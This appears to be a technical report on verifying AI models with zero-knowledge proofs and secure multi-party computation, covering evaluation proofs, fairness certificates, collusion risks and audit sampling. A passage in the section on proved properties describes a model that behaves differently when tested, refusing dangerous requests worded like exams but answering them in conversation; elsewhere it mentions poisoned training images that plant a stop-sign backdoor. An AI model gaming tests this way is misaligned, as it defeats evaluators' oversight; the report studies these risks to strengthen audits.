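In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of such proofs on many kinds of model. Their software converts a model from a standard file format into equations, so the developer doesn't need to design a proof system for each model. Proving one output took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters and 142 seconds for an image generator with about a million. For nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters, it took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB file of precomputed data.

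At that speed, proving 10,000 one-token answers from nanoGPT would take about 322 days on one machine. FlashProve would take about 26 hours on one H100, with a model more than a million times larger. It can handle multiple-choice questions that fit within its context limit. Scores on tests that require long answers are much harder to prove. If the model has to write a program, a private proof of the score must cover every token in the right order and then the program's execution.

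The developer also has to decide how much to publish. The simplest option is to bundle the proofs with all the model's answers, but a competitor could use these to train a copy of the model. A proof that reveals only the overall score avoids this, but it also hides patterns that outsiders might have noticed. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. If only the overall score is public, an auditor has to think to ask for separate scores for each group.

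### Audits of training data and recommendations

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets an auditor ask about the training data as well as the model. The developer first commits to its dataset and final weights, and proves that training on this dataset produced these weights. This proof prevents the developer from committing to a dataset that would pass the audit but was never used for training. The auditor can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer computes it privately and proves that the result is correct.

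Both models were small. One was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with roughly 3.5 million parameters at full size, and the other was a film recommender based on a Facebook design. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained the models without proofs and estimated what proving the whole training runs would cost at cloud prices.

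| Audit | What the auditor wants to know | Test case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Whether an item ranks lower than it should | Film recommender, 600 samples, within 5% | $0.42 |
| Censorship | The same | 14,979 samples, within 1% | $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | How different inputs or settings would change the recommendations | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |
| Copyright | Whether any training image resembles a given work | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
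| Demographic | How the training data divides among groups | The same photographs | $108 |

These prices are low for an audit, but they cover very little data. At the copyright audit's rate of about 10 cents per image, auditing a dataset of a billion images would cost $100 million.

The copyright audit also depends on how the software measures resemblance. The software extracts numerical features from each image and shows that no image has features close to those of the protected work. A court might find two pictures similar even if their features are far apart. If training started from a public pre-trained model, as the protocol allows, the audit does not cover the data used to train that model.

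ZkAudit does not protect against someone manipulating the training data. Luck and colleagues found that this can undermine proofs of *differential privacy*, a method that adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. If the developer duplicates a person's record, that person gets less than the certified level of protection. Making the developer commit before the audit doesn't help, because the developer still chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that a proof could rule out duplicates, but they leave designing an efficient and secure scheme to future work.

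### Group fairness

Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and a model can satisfy one while violating another. *Statistical parity* compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among people who deserve that decision, such as borrowers who would repay.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay. A model that approves exactly the 100 people who would repay has no gap in equal opportunity but a gap of 20 percentage points in statistical parity. Another model approves 50 of the 60 people in A who would repay, all 40 in B who would, and 10 in B who wouldn't. It approves 50 people from each group, so it has no gap in statistical parity, but its gap in equal opportunity is about 17 points. Each model's developer could truthfully prove that the model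 is fair by one of the two definitions.

The direct way to prove that a hidden model is fair is to run it on a test set and prove that it produced each answer, but this is slow and establishes fairness only on that set. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a limit on how unfair the model can be from its weights and some statistics about the population, such as the average income in each group and how far individual incomes lie from that average.

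A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose a model computes z = 2x from one feature x and passes z through a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 0.25. The two groups' averages of x differ by 0.1, and each person's x is within 0.05 of their group's average. The averages of z then differ by 0.2, and each person's z is within 0.1 of their group's average. The groups' average outputs can therefore differ by at most 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, whoever the individual applicants are.

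FairZK needed 343 seconds to prove such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters. The guarantee holds for any population that fits the statistics, which could come from a national census. It may not hold for a bank's customers if they differ from the country as a whole. Such limits can also be loose, so a fair model may fail to get a useful certificate.

### Individual fairness and robustness

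*Individual fairness* means that similar people get similar decisions. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built FairProof, which can prove this for inputs close to a particular one. It goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the network. According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest model it handled had 130 parameters.

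FairProof relies on a link between individual fairness and *local robustness*. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if every input within a distance ε of x₀ gets the same label. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the developer can't test them all, but can calculate a range for the output of each neuron, layer by layer. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a neuron computes 2x − 1, its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer's ranges are calculated from that one. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for every other label, every input in the range gets the original label.

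*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, a system that uses a more precise version of this idea called CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between two sloping lines. The developer finds the lines with ordinary software, which is fast, and proves only that they are valid. Checking four points is enough to show that a line stays above an S-shaped curve over a whole interval. The gap between them is smallest either at an end of the interval or where their slopes are equal, and the curve has any given slope at no more than two points.

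The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested have 2.9 million parameters and recognise handwritten digits. Proving robustness around one image took 226 to 334 seconds on a single processor core, depending on the type of neuron, and checking took 10 to 14 seconds. For simplicity, their test software omitted the parts that make the proofs zero-knowledge. They expect these parts to increase the proving time by only a small constant factor.

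Methods like CROWN often give inconclusive results. In 100 tests per model, CROWN certified 54 cases for a model that sorts medical questions by risk, but only three for a model that detects text written by robots. In the other cases, the model may be fragile or the estimated ranges may be too wide, so an auditor shouldn't treat a missing certificate as evidence of a fault.

### How rounding can certify a false property

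CROWN and similar methods assume exact arithmetic, but the proofs use whole numbers and have to round. *Azkaban* (2026), by Baluta, Sankha Das and three other researchers, points out that earlier systems overlooked the effect of rounding on the guarantee, so they could certify a property that the model lacks.

For example, suppose a lender's model computes a risk score of 0.7x from an applicant's input x, and the lender rejects everyone with a score above 0.8. The developer wants to prove that the lender accepts every applicant with x between 0.9 and 1.2. The exact scores run from 0.63 to 0.84, so the claim is false, since an applicant with x = 1.2 is rejected. But if the proof system keeps one decimal place and always rounds down, it gets a range of 0.6 to 0.8, and the developer can prove the false claim.

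Rounding the lower end down and the upper end up prevents the false proof, because the resulting range, 0.6 to 0.9, contains every true score. However, the wider range also makes some true claims impossible to prove. If the lender rejected only scores above 0.85, it would accept all these applicants, but the developer could not prove this without keeping more decimal places.

Azkaban applies this kind of outward rounding throughout the network. It works for ordinary layered networks and the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and it can certify robustness as well as individual fairness. Even with this rounding, it cuts total proof time by up to a factor of about 100 compared with the best earlier protocol for individual fairness.

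Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA is faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs, but they have only experimental evidence that its rounding is harmless. On the digit models, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3%. PANDA certified every case that CROWN did, but they tested it only on those cases, so the experiment could not have revealed a case where PANDA wrongly certifies a model that CROWN rejects. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee even for the whole-number version of the model, and they suggest adapting Azkaban's method. Until someone does, Azkaban is the safer choice for an audit, because a dishonest developer could look for a model that passes only because of rounding.

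### From a proved property to a safe system

None of these fairness and robustness systems has certified a large language model. For the products that leading developers sell, the realistic option is to prove a test score. Such a proof can show that the committed model passed a safety test, but not that the model is safe to use, although the developer would probably like to draw that conclusion. That depends on the quality of the test, since a verifiable evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues write.

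A developer can choose favourable results without falsifying any of them. Suppose it commits to 20 models, each of which gets half of all possible questions right, and gives each a fresh ten-question test. There is a 68% chance that at least one scores eight or more, and the developer can publish a proof of that score and withhold the other results. An auditor can correct for this only with a complete record of the attempts.

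Leaked questions can undermine the audit of any property that the auditor measures on a test set. Besides the accuracy attack described earlier, Luck and colleagues trained models whose statistical parity gap was close to zero on the audit data and close to the maximum elsewhere. The attacks also worked when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data.

Even a secret, well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. A model might refuse every dangerous request worded like an exam question but answer the same request in an ordinary conversation. The weights are the same in both cases, so a commitment to them offers no protection. Testing the model on real use helps. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025), by Franzese, Shamsabadi, Luck and Haddadi, presents OATH, which certifies group fairness on the queries that a service receives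 after deployment. Testing on real use also accounts for populations that change over time, but it is less suited to rare dangers, because a week of ordinary traffic may not contain a single serious request for help with a biological weapon.

Proving that a model is harmless is harder than proving that it is fair, because there is no agreed formula for harm. A developer can compute both definitions of fairness, even though they conflict, but whether an answer about chemistry is harmful depends on what the reader already knows and could do with it. A developer could have a second model grade the answers and prove that the grading model ran correctly. That would show only that this grader found the answers harmless, and the grader could miss some kinds of harm.

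These objections apply equally to unproved test scores, and a proof does remove some uncertainty. It establishes which model got which score on which test, so the developer can't take the score from a stronger model, change the marking afterwards or quietly drop the questions that went badly. If the model later helps someone do harm, and a proof of inference ties the harmful answer to the same commitment, investigators know that the tested model produced it. They can then look for the fault in the test without first having to determine whether the developer swapped the model.

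## Auditing by joint computation on secret data

To prove a test score, a developer has to run its model on the questions, so it has to see them. An evaluator such as ARC Prize, which keeps some of its tasks private, could use those tasks for only one such audit. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets both parties learn the score while the evaluator keeps its questions secret and the developer keeps its weights secret.

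### Secret sharing

Most MPC protocols for machine learning begin by splitting each secret number into random-looking *shares*. Suppose a developer and an auditor calculate modulo 11, and the developer holds the secret x = 3. The developer picks a random number, say 5, sends it to the auditor and keeps 3 − 5 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. The shares 9 and 5 add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11. The auditor's share is a random number, so it reveals nothing about x.

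The auditor splits its own secret, y = 4, in the same way, keeping 7 and sending the developer 8. To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. Modulo 11, the developer gets 9 + 8 = 6 and the auditor gets 5 + 7 = 1. These are shares of 7, the correct sum, and the parties did not have to exchange any messages to compute them.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplication is harder because (9 + 5) × (8 + 7) includes products such as 9 × 7, where each party knows only one factor. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The parties hold all three only as shares. With a = 5 and b = 6, c is 30, or 8 modulo 11.

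| | Value | Developer's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| a | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| c | 8 | 10 | 9 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result. The developer announces 5 and the auditor 4, so both learn that d = x − a = 9.
2. They do the same with y and b. Both announce 10, so e = y − b = 20, which is 9.
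3. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product xy equals de + db + ea + c. In full, that is 81 + 54 + 45 + 8 = 188, which is 1 modulo 11, the same as 3 × 4 = 12.
4. Neither party knows a, b or c, so each puts its own shares into the formula, and only the developer adds de. The developer gets 208, which is 10, and the auditor gets 90, which is 2. These are shares of 12, or 1.

The auditor knows that x − a = 9, but a could be any number from 0 to 10, so x could be too. The parties can use each triple only once, because if the developer hid a second secret with the same a, the auditor could subtract the two announced values and learn the difference between the secrets.

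Normally the parties keep the product in shares, use it in the next step, and reveal only the final result. If they revealed this product, the developer could solve 3y = 1 and find that y = 4. MPC hides the intermediate values, but it doesn't hide what a party can work out from the result.

The parties can make triples before the audit, because triples do not depend on the secrets. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes one method, which uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each party picks random shares of a and b. The auditor encrypts its share of b and sends it to the developer, which multiplies it by its own share of a, adds a random number and sends the result back. The auditor decrypts the result and keeps it as a share, while the developer keeps the negative of the random number. They then swap roles to get shares of the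 product of the auditor's share of a and the developer's share of b.

Other operations are slow. In 2018 the best MPC software took more than 15 milliseconds to multiply two 64-bit floating-point numbers. At that speed, 7 billion multiplications, about what a 7-billion-parameter model needs for one token, would take more than three years if done one after another. MPC systems therefore use whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, as most proofs of inference do. They also replace curved functions with simpler ones. SecureML (2017), for example, replaces the S-shaped sigmoid with three straight lines.

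### Which audits need a joint computation

An audit needs MPC or a trusted go-between whenever the calculation depends on data the developer must not see, such as private test questions, a rival company's training data, or the ethnicity of the people a model makes decisions about.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have secrets | The prover | Every party |
| Who has to take part | The prover alone, for a zkSNARK | All computing parties, at the same time |
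| Who can check the result | Anyone, for a zkSNARK | The parties; outsiders usually have to trust at least one of them |
| Effect of collusion | None on soundness | The parties can pool their shares and read the secrets |

The guarantee also depends on how the parties may misbehave. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may also send false values. *Cerebro* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) found that semi-honest protocols can be 61 to 3,300 times faster than protocols that protect against malicious parties. An audit usually needs the slower kind, because assuming that the developer follows the rules would defeat much of the audit's purpose.

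### Certifying fairness without seeing protected attributes

Checking whether a lender's model discriminates by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity. Many applicants would rather not tell the lender, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) presents a check in which neither the lender nor the regulator learns the applicants' ethnicity.

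Each applicant encodes the protected attribute as a number z, picks a random number r below 2^64, and sends z − r to the lender and r to the regulator. The regulator also gets the applicant's ordinary data, such as income, and the lender enters its model. Together they compute whether the groups' approval rates are close enough. If the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the ratio is 75%, so the model would fail a rule that requires 80%. Both parties learn whether the model passed. Applicants can also split their ordinary data between the two parties in the same way, which roughly doubles the computation.

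A lender could have a fair model certified and then use a different one. To prevent this, the joint computation also produces a SHA-256 hash of the certified model, which the regulator keeps. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask the regulator to check the decision. The lender enters its model again, and the joint computation checks it against the hash, runs it on the applicant's data and shows whether the certified model would have made the same decision.

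This catches a swapped model only if someone challenges a decision that the certified model would have made differently. People who received a loan have no reason to challenge the decision, and those who were refused may not know that they can.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the lender and the regulator are semi-honest and do not collude. If they pooled their shares, they could read every applicant's ethnicity. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that a regulator has no incentive to do this. Their argument is reasonable for a data protection authority, but less so for a government that wants the data.

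### Cerebro and the party that has lost its data

Cerebro is a platform that lets several organisations train a model on their combined data without showing each other their data. Zheng and colleagues give the example of car companies that jointly train a system to recognise road signs. One of them adds doctored images that make the system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever a certain pattern is present. The others notice only when something goes wrong on the road, and they can't inspect the images because the training was private.

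Cerebro therefore makes each company responsible for its data from the start:

1. Before training, each company commits to its data, signs the commitment and sends it to the others.
2. The joint computation checks that the data each company enters matches its commitment, and stops if it does not.
3. If a problem appears later, the companies send the signed commitments to an outside auditor, who checks that everyone received the same ones.
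4. The auditor runs a separate two-party computation with each company. It checks the company's data against the commitment, then runs an agreed test, such as a search for images that resemble the doctored ones.

The auditor never sees the data, but the companies have to trust it not to collude with any of them, to follow the protocol and to finish the computation. The audit can also detect the doctored images only if the agreed test recognises them.

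In protocols designed to withstand malicious parties, if one party sends false values, the others notice that a check has failed but often can't tell who caused it. A guilty company could use this to ruin an audit without being identified. When the outside auditor deals with one company at a time, it knows who is to blame. Cerebro treats any company that is offline or breaks off the audit as malicious.

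Under this rule, a company that says it has lost its data fails the audit. The commitment can't replace the data, because nobody can recover the data from it. The rule is harsh on a company whose disk really failed, but a more lenient rule would give every guilty company an easy excuse. The rule is fair only if companies know in advance how long they must keep their data, and a regulator would probably want to treat a documented accident differently from a refusal to provide the data.

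### Audits of models trained and run under MPC

Cerebro's audit covers each company's data separately. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, which can audit the training data, the model and a particular prediction together, long after the prediction was made.

The customer gets a 720-byte receipt with each prediction. It contains commitments to the training data, the model, the customer's input and the prediction, along with the parties' signatures. If the customer later questions the prediction, everyone enters their data into a new joint computation, which checks the data against the receipt and then runs one of a fixed list of audits. The audits can show which training examples or input features influenced the prediction most, or whether the model would give similar people the same prediction. The list has to be fixed because otherwise someone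 could request an "audit" that outputs the model's weights.

The main difficulty is checking the commitments. To check a hash, the parties must recompute it under MPC, where the scrambling steps that make a hash secure are very slow. Kilbertus and colleagues reported that this took a fraction of a second for small models. Cerebro can use *Pedersen commitments*, which are easier to check, but each number needs its own commitment, so a customer's receipt for a model with 85 million parameters would take up 11 GB.

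Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. The numbers 3, 4 and 2 become 3B + 4B² + 2B³, and the owner publishes a short commitment to this polynomial. During the audit, the parties pick a random value for B, such as 2, and evaluate the polynomial on their shares. This takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so each party can do it alone. The result is 6 + 16 + 16 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial has the same value at that point. If the owner had entered 3, 5 and 2 into the audit instead, the result would be 42, which is 9 modulo 11, and the proof would fail. In practice the modulus is a very large prime, and the owner adds a random number so that the result reveals nothing about the data.

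Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc on Amazon's cloud with three semi-honest computing parties on a fast local network. The table shows how long one pass through the training data takes and how much time each kind of commitment adds. Some of the longer times are estimates from shorter runs.

| Model | Parameters | Training under MPC | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 hashes | Added by Pedersen commitments |
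|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h | 22 h |
| Small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| BERT, a language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc makes the commitments efficient, but training remains slow. Training BERT on 2,500 examples took 5.4 days, and BERT is thousands of times smaller than the models that most interest regulators. Lycklama and colleagues did not test BERT with malicious parties on a long-distance network, because training in that setting was beyond the state of the art and auditing was at the edge of what was possible.

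Arc also works when a company trains or runs the model on its own machines without MPC. The company then has to supply a zero-knowledge proof of training or inference in place of the computing parties' signatures. This setup is more realistic for large models because only the audit would need MPC.

### Verifying inference with privacy protocols

A protocol that hides the user's input from a server can also let the user check the server's work with little computation. The user can include test questions in the hidden input, and the server can't distinguish them from the real ones.

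Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, hide three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt. The model processes them separately from the rest, so they don't affect the answer. The user compares the model's scores for these tokens with a table that a trusted party calculated in advance. The scores work well for identifying the model. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure, while one step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471.

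A server could still skip a few tokens to save computation, and this would go undetected if none of them were the hidden ones. Pal and colleagues therefore add one of 100 secret noise patterns to the rest of the prompt, and a small program tries to recognise the pattern in the server's output. A server that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern.

Using SIGMA, an existing system for two-party MPC, the protocol took 22.1 seconds for one token from Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same type of chip. The reported speedup is about 15 times.

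The speed comes at the cost of a weaker guarantee:

- If the two computing parties collude, they can find the hidden tokens and fake the rest.
- A server that skips a token has up to a 1% chance of guessing the noise pattern, whereas a false proof has practically no chance of passing.
- The program recognises the right pattern about 99% of the time. If its errors at 128 positions were independent, an honest server would pass a strict check only 28% of the time.
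- The weights have to be public, and a trusted party has to prepare the table and train the program.

The comparison also favours MPC because zkLLM is inefficient for short prompts. zkLLM takes only about twice as long for a model nearly twice as large and a text 16 times as long. The newer FlashProve is faster than both. Per active parameter and token, it takes about a seventh of the time that Pal and colleagues' protocol takes for a single request, though on a newer chip.

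Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, split inference between two servers, which may both be malicious but must not collude. Their protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and adds no work for the servers beyond running the model. A user needs 179 MB of local storage to use Llama 2 70B this way, compared with 140 GB to run it locally.

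In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the user checks the answers with information that the model's owner publishes along with the weights, instead of hiding tokens in the prompt. The paper points out that whoever prepares this information must not collude with the server. In an audit of a developer that runs its own model, someone other than the developer would therefore have to prepare it.

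Merbaum and colleagues' system requires only one server, which does the large matrix multiplications while the user's computer does everything else. The user hides each number from the server by adding a random mask. For example, to multiply 4 by a weight of 7, the user can add a mask of 9, send 13, get back 91, and subtract 7 × 9 = 63 to get 28. For a whole matrix, calculating the amount to subtract would normally take as much work as the multiplication itself. The system builds its masks from a small number of random values, so the user can calculate this amount quickly from a table prepared in advance.

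The user checks the results with a version of Freivalds' check. Anyone can confirm that the tables are right, so the method needs no trusted party. Without the masks, a laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, while FlashProve needs almost a minute to prove one token. With the masks, every multiplication takes a round of messages between the user's computer and the server, so they need a very fast connection. The tables also take up much more storage than in the protocol by Gupta and colleagues.

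Both this system and the two-server protocol need public weights, so neither could audit a closed model such as Claude or GPT. They could help an evaluator test a large open model on rented machines without revealing the test questions to the machines' owner.

Some methods need less computation because they skip the cryptography and send the server the model's internal values instead of the prompt. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered the original prompts from such values with almost perfect accuracy for several open models. An evaluator should not rely on these methods to keep its questions secret.

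### Collusion and communication

The risk from collusion depends on whose secrets are at stake. If a developer and an evaluator run a two-party computation, each protects its own secret and has no reason to give its shares away. The risk is greater when the data belongs to people who are not taking part, such as the loan applicants in *Blind Justice*, or when the owners hand their data to outside computing parties. In the three-party protocols used to test Arc, any two parties can read everything if they collude.

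Collusion is also hard to detect. Two parties can follow the protocol and combine their shares years later, and the audit record will still look normal. Choosing parties with opposing interests and requiring them to delete their shares after the audit both lower the risk.

The other practical limit is communication. In the simplest protocol, each party must announce two numbers for every multiplication. With 64-bit numbers, 7 billion multiplications would mean sending 112 GB in each direction for a single token. Triples made of whole matrices greatly reduce the traffic, because the parties announce each matrix only once. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a related technique prepared triples up to 16 times faster on a fast network and 55 times faster on a slow one.

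Delay is harder to avoid, because each layer of a model has to wait for the one before it. If a round trip between two cities takes 80 milliseconds and a model needs 100 rounds of messages per token, the parties wait eight seconds per token. Pal and colleagues report almost the same time on a local network (22.1 seconds) as on a slow one with a delay of 60 milliseconds (22.2 seconds). A difference of 0.1 seconds leaves time for only one or two messages, so the slow connection in their test was probably the one between the user and the servers. Two organisations in different cities would likely wait longer.

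### Connecting the tested model to the served model

MPC guarantees that the parties calculated correctly with the numbers they entered. A developer could enter a specially prepared, cautious model, get an excellent safety score and continue to sell another one. A commitment closes part of this gap:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights it serves.
2. The evaluator commits to its questions and answer key, so that it can't change the marking afterwards.
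3. Both enter their data as shares, and the joint computation checks the shares against the commitments.
4. The computation marks the answers and reveals only the score.
5. When the developer serves customers, it proves under the same commitment that its answers come from the tested model.

Without the last step, the score is for the committed model, but nobody knows whether customers get that model. That step also requires the test and the service to use the same arithmetic. If the two systems use different kinds of commitment, the developer has to prove that both commitments are to the same weights.

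This procedure lets the evaluator reuse its questions, because the developer never sees them. But each score reveals a little information. If the evaluator tested the same model on 100 questions and then on 99 of them, the difference between the scores would show whether the model got the missing question right. The evaluator should therefore limit how many scores it releases.

The designs described here are research prototypes, and the ones that protect the weights have handled only small models. Secure hardware is the more practical option for privately testing a large closed model. The developer and the evaluator both send their secrets to a chip that keeps them hidden from the machine's owner. Merbaum and colleagues consider the speed of such systems practical, but note that the systems' security guarantees do not always hold. South uses both MPC and secure hardware to let language models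 search private documents. An evaluator could divide the work similarly, using MPC for small calculations on the most sensitive data, such as protected attributes, and secure hardware to run the model.

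## What share of operations has to be checked

Proofs take so much computation that a developer serving millions of people can prove only a small part of what its model does. How much it has to prove depends mostly on how often it cheats, and much less on the total number of requests.

### The detection formula

Suppose a provider breaks the rules on a share α of its requests, for example by answering them with a cheaper model. An auditor picks one request at random and demands a proof. The request is a bad one with probability α, and the check then exposes it with probability d, so the audit succeeds with probability αd. After n independent audits, the detection probability is

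P = 1 − (1 − αd)^n.

To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one bad request, the auditor needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − αd) audits, where α is the share of requests that are bad and d is the probability that an audit catches a bad one. This is close to 3/(αd) when αd is small. If 1% of requests are bad and the check never misses one, the auditor needs 299 audits. The formula does not depend on the total number of requests, so 299 audits are enough for a service with 100,000 requests a day and for one with 100 million.

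| Share of bad requests (α) | Detection per audit (d) | Audits for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | About 30,000 |
| 0.03% | 100% | About 10,000 |
| One in a million | 100% | About 3 million |

The row for 0.03% corresponds to the unlabelled restriction on Claude Fable 5. A sample of 4,000 requests would have had about a 30% chance of missing it, while 10,000 would probably have been enough.

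*SciCheck* (2026) reports a test of the formula on training runs. The verifier reran ten random segments of each run and compared the results with the saved weights. By the formula, at most 35% of runs should pass if 10% of their segments are fabricated, and at most 3% if 30% are. The measured rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. The 49% came from one type of network, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the verifier happened to pick no fabricated segments, so the runs passed by chance and not because the comparison failed.

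The rate α has to describe the requests that the auditor samples. If the auditor draws from all recorded traffic, α is the provider's true rate, but if the auditor sends test questions, α is the rate for those questions. The Fable 5 restriction affected answers about AI development, so an auditor who asked only about school mathematics would never have detected it.

### Why IMMACULATE needs 3,000 audits

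The check itself can be unreliable when the provider serves a floating-point model, because a bad answer may look like honest rounding. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed an audit for this case:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model.
2. With every answer, it sends the customer a commitment to the scores from which the served model chose each token. The provider keeps about 1 KB of data per token.
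3. The auditor poses as a customer. Once it has the answer, it reveals itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model, forces it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far its scores lie from the recorded ones.

Rounding rarely produces a large gap, so the auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens have large gaps. Guo and colleagues set the limits so that, by their estimate, the auditor would flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers.

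With these limits, an audit caught 42–99% of answers in which a much smaller model had replaced Llama 3 70B or Qwen3-32B. It caught only 1.3–10.3% of answers produced by the right model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. Guo and colleagues therefore assume a detection rate of 1% per audit. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, αd is 0.1%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 audits.

They suggest running that many audits every day and tolerating up to three flagged answers, so that a few false alarms do not lead to an honest provider being judged a cheat. This lowers the chance of catching the cheat on a given day from 95% to about 35%, but the provider would still have only about a two in a million chance of going a month without being caught. Under the same rule, an auditor would need about 7,750 audits to have a 95% chance of catching the cheat in a single day.

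The assumption that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests is reasonable if the motive is to save money, since cheating on a handful of requests saves almost nothing. It doesn't fit a provider that wants to alter a few particular answers. If violations occurred on 0.03% of requests and the detection rate was 1%, the auditor would need about a million audits. The provider also must not be able to recognise the auditor, since otherwise it could answer the auditor honestly and cheat everyone else.

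### Finding one bad request

With one violation per million requests, the formula gives about 3 million audits. For a service with a billion requests, 1,000 of them violations, this is only 0.3% of the traffic. For a service with a million requests and one violation, it is more than the total number of requests, because the formula assumes the auditor can pick the same request repeatedly.

If there is only one bad request and the auditor never picks a request twice, the chance of finding it equals the share of requests checked, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of them. If there are k bad requests and the auditor checks a share f of a large number of requests, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)^k.

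| Violations in the period | Share to check for 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

*Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (2026), which is about validating program outputs rather than AI audits, gives a similar example. A random audit of 299 out of 5,000 records misses a single bad record about 94% of the time, but it would almost certainly detect a fault that affected 1% of the records.

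A small audit rate is therefore good at catching systematic cheating but nearly useless for finding one particular bad request. Unreliable checks make that request even harder to find. If each check detects a bad request only 1% of the time, an auditor who checked every request would still have only a 1% chance of identifying the bad one.

Isolated violations can matter more than systematic ones. For example, a provider might alter one answer to hide its model's part in an accident. Auditing on suspicion is the better defence against such violations. If the provider has committed to every request, a customer or investigator can point to a disputed answer and demand a proof for it. Guo and colleagues found that committing reduced serving speed by 1% or less. But this defence only works if someone becomes suspicious and the provider recorded the request.

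### Random entries of a matrix product

An auditor can also sample within a single computation. The training audit by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues checks 4,605 random entries from most matrix products. If 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. This chance again does not depend on the size of the matrix. For a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, the auditor checks about one entry in 7,300.

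A single wrong entry in that product would have a 99.99% chance of going undetected. The error usually has little effect in a training step, where the entry is one of millions, but in the last layer of a language model, one wrong score can change the chosen token.

### Seal, Then Sample

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, apply this idea to inference. Both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol in its own network, so they have a commercial interest in it. Their software splits a model into chunks of about half a layer each. The provider commits to (or "seals") the values at every boundary between chunks before it learns which chunks it has to prove. It always has to prove the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

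The table compares proofs of different numbers of chunks from the same computation by TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The last column gives the chance that the sample includes a particular false chunk that is not at either end of the computation.

| Random chunks | Chunks proved, of 47 | Time to seal and prove | Proof size | Chance of catching one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
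| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

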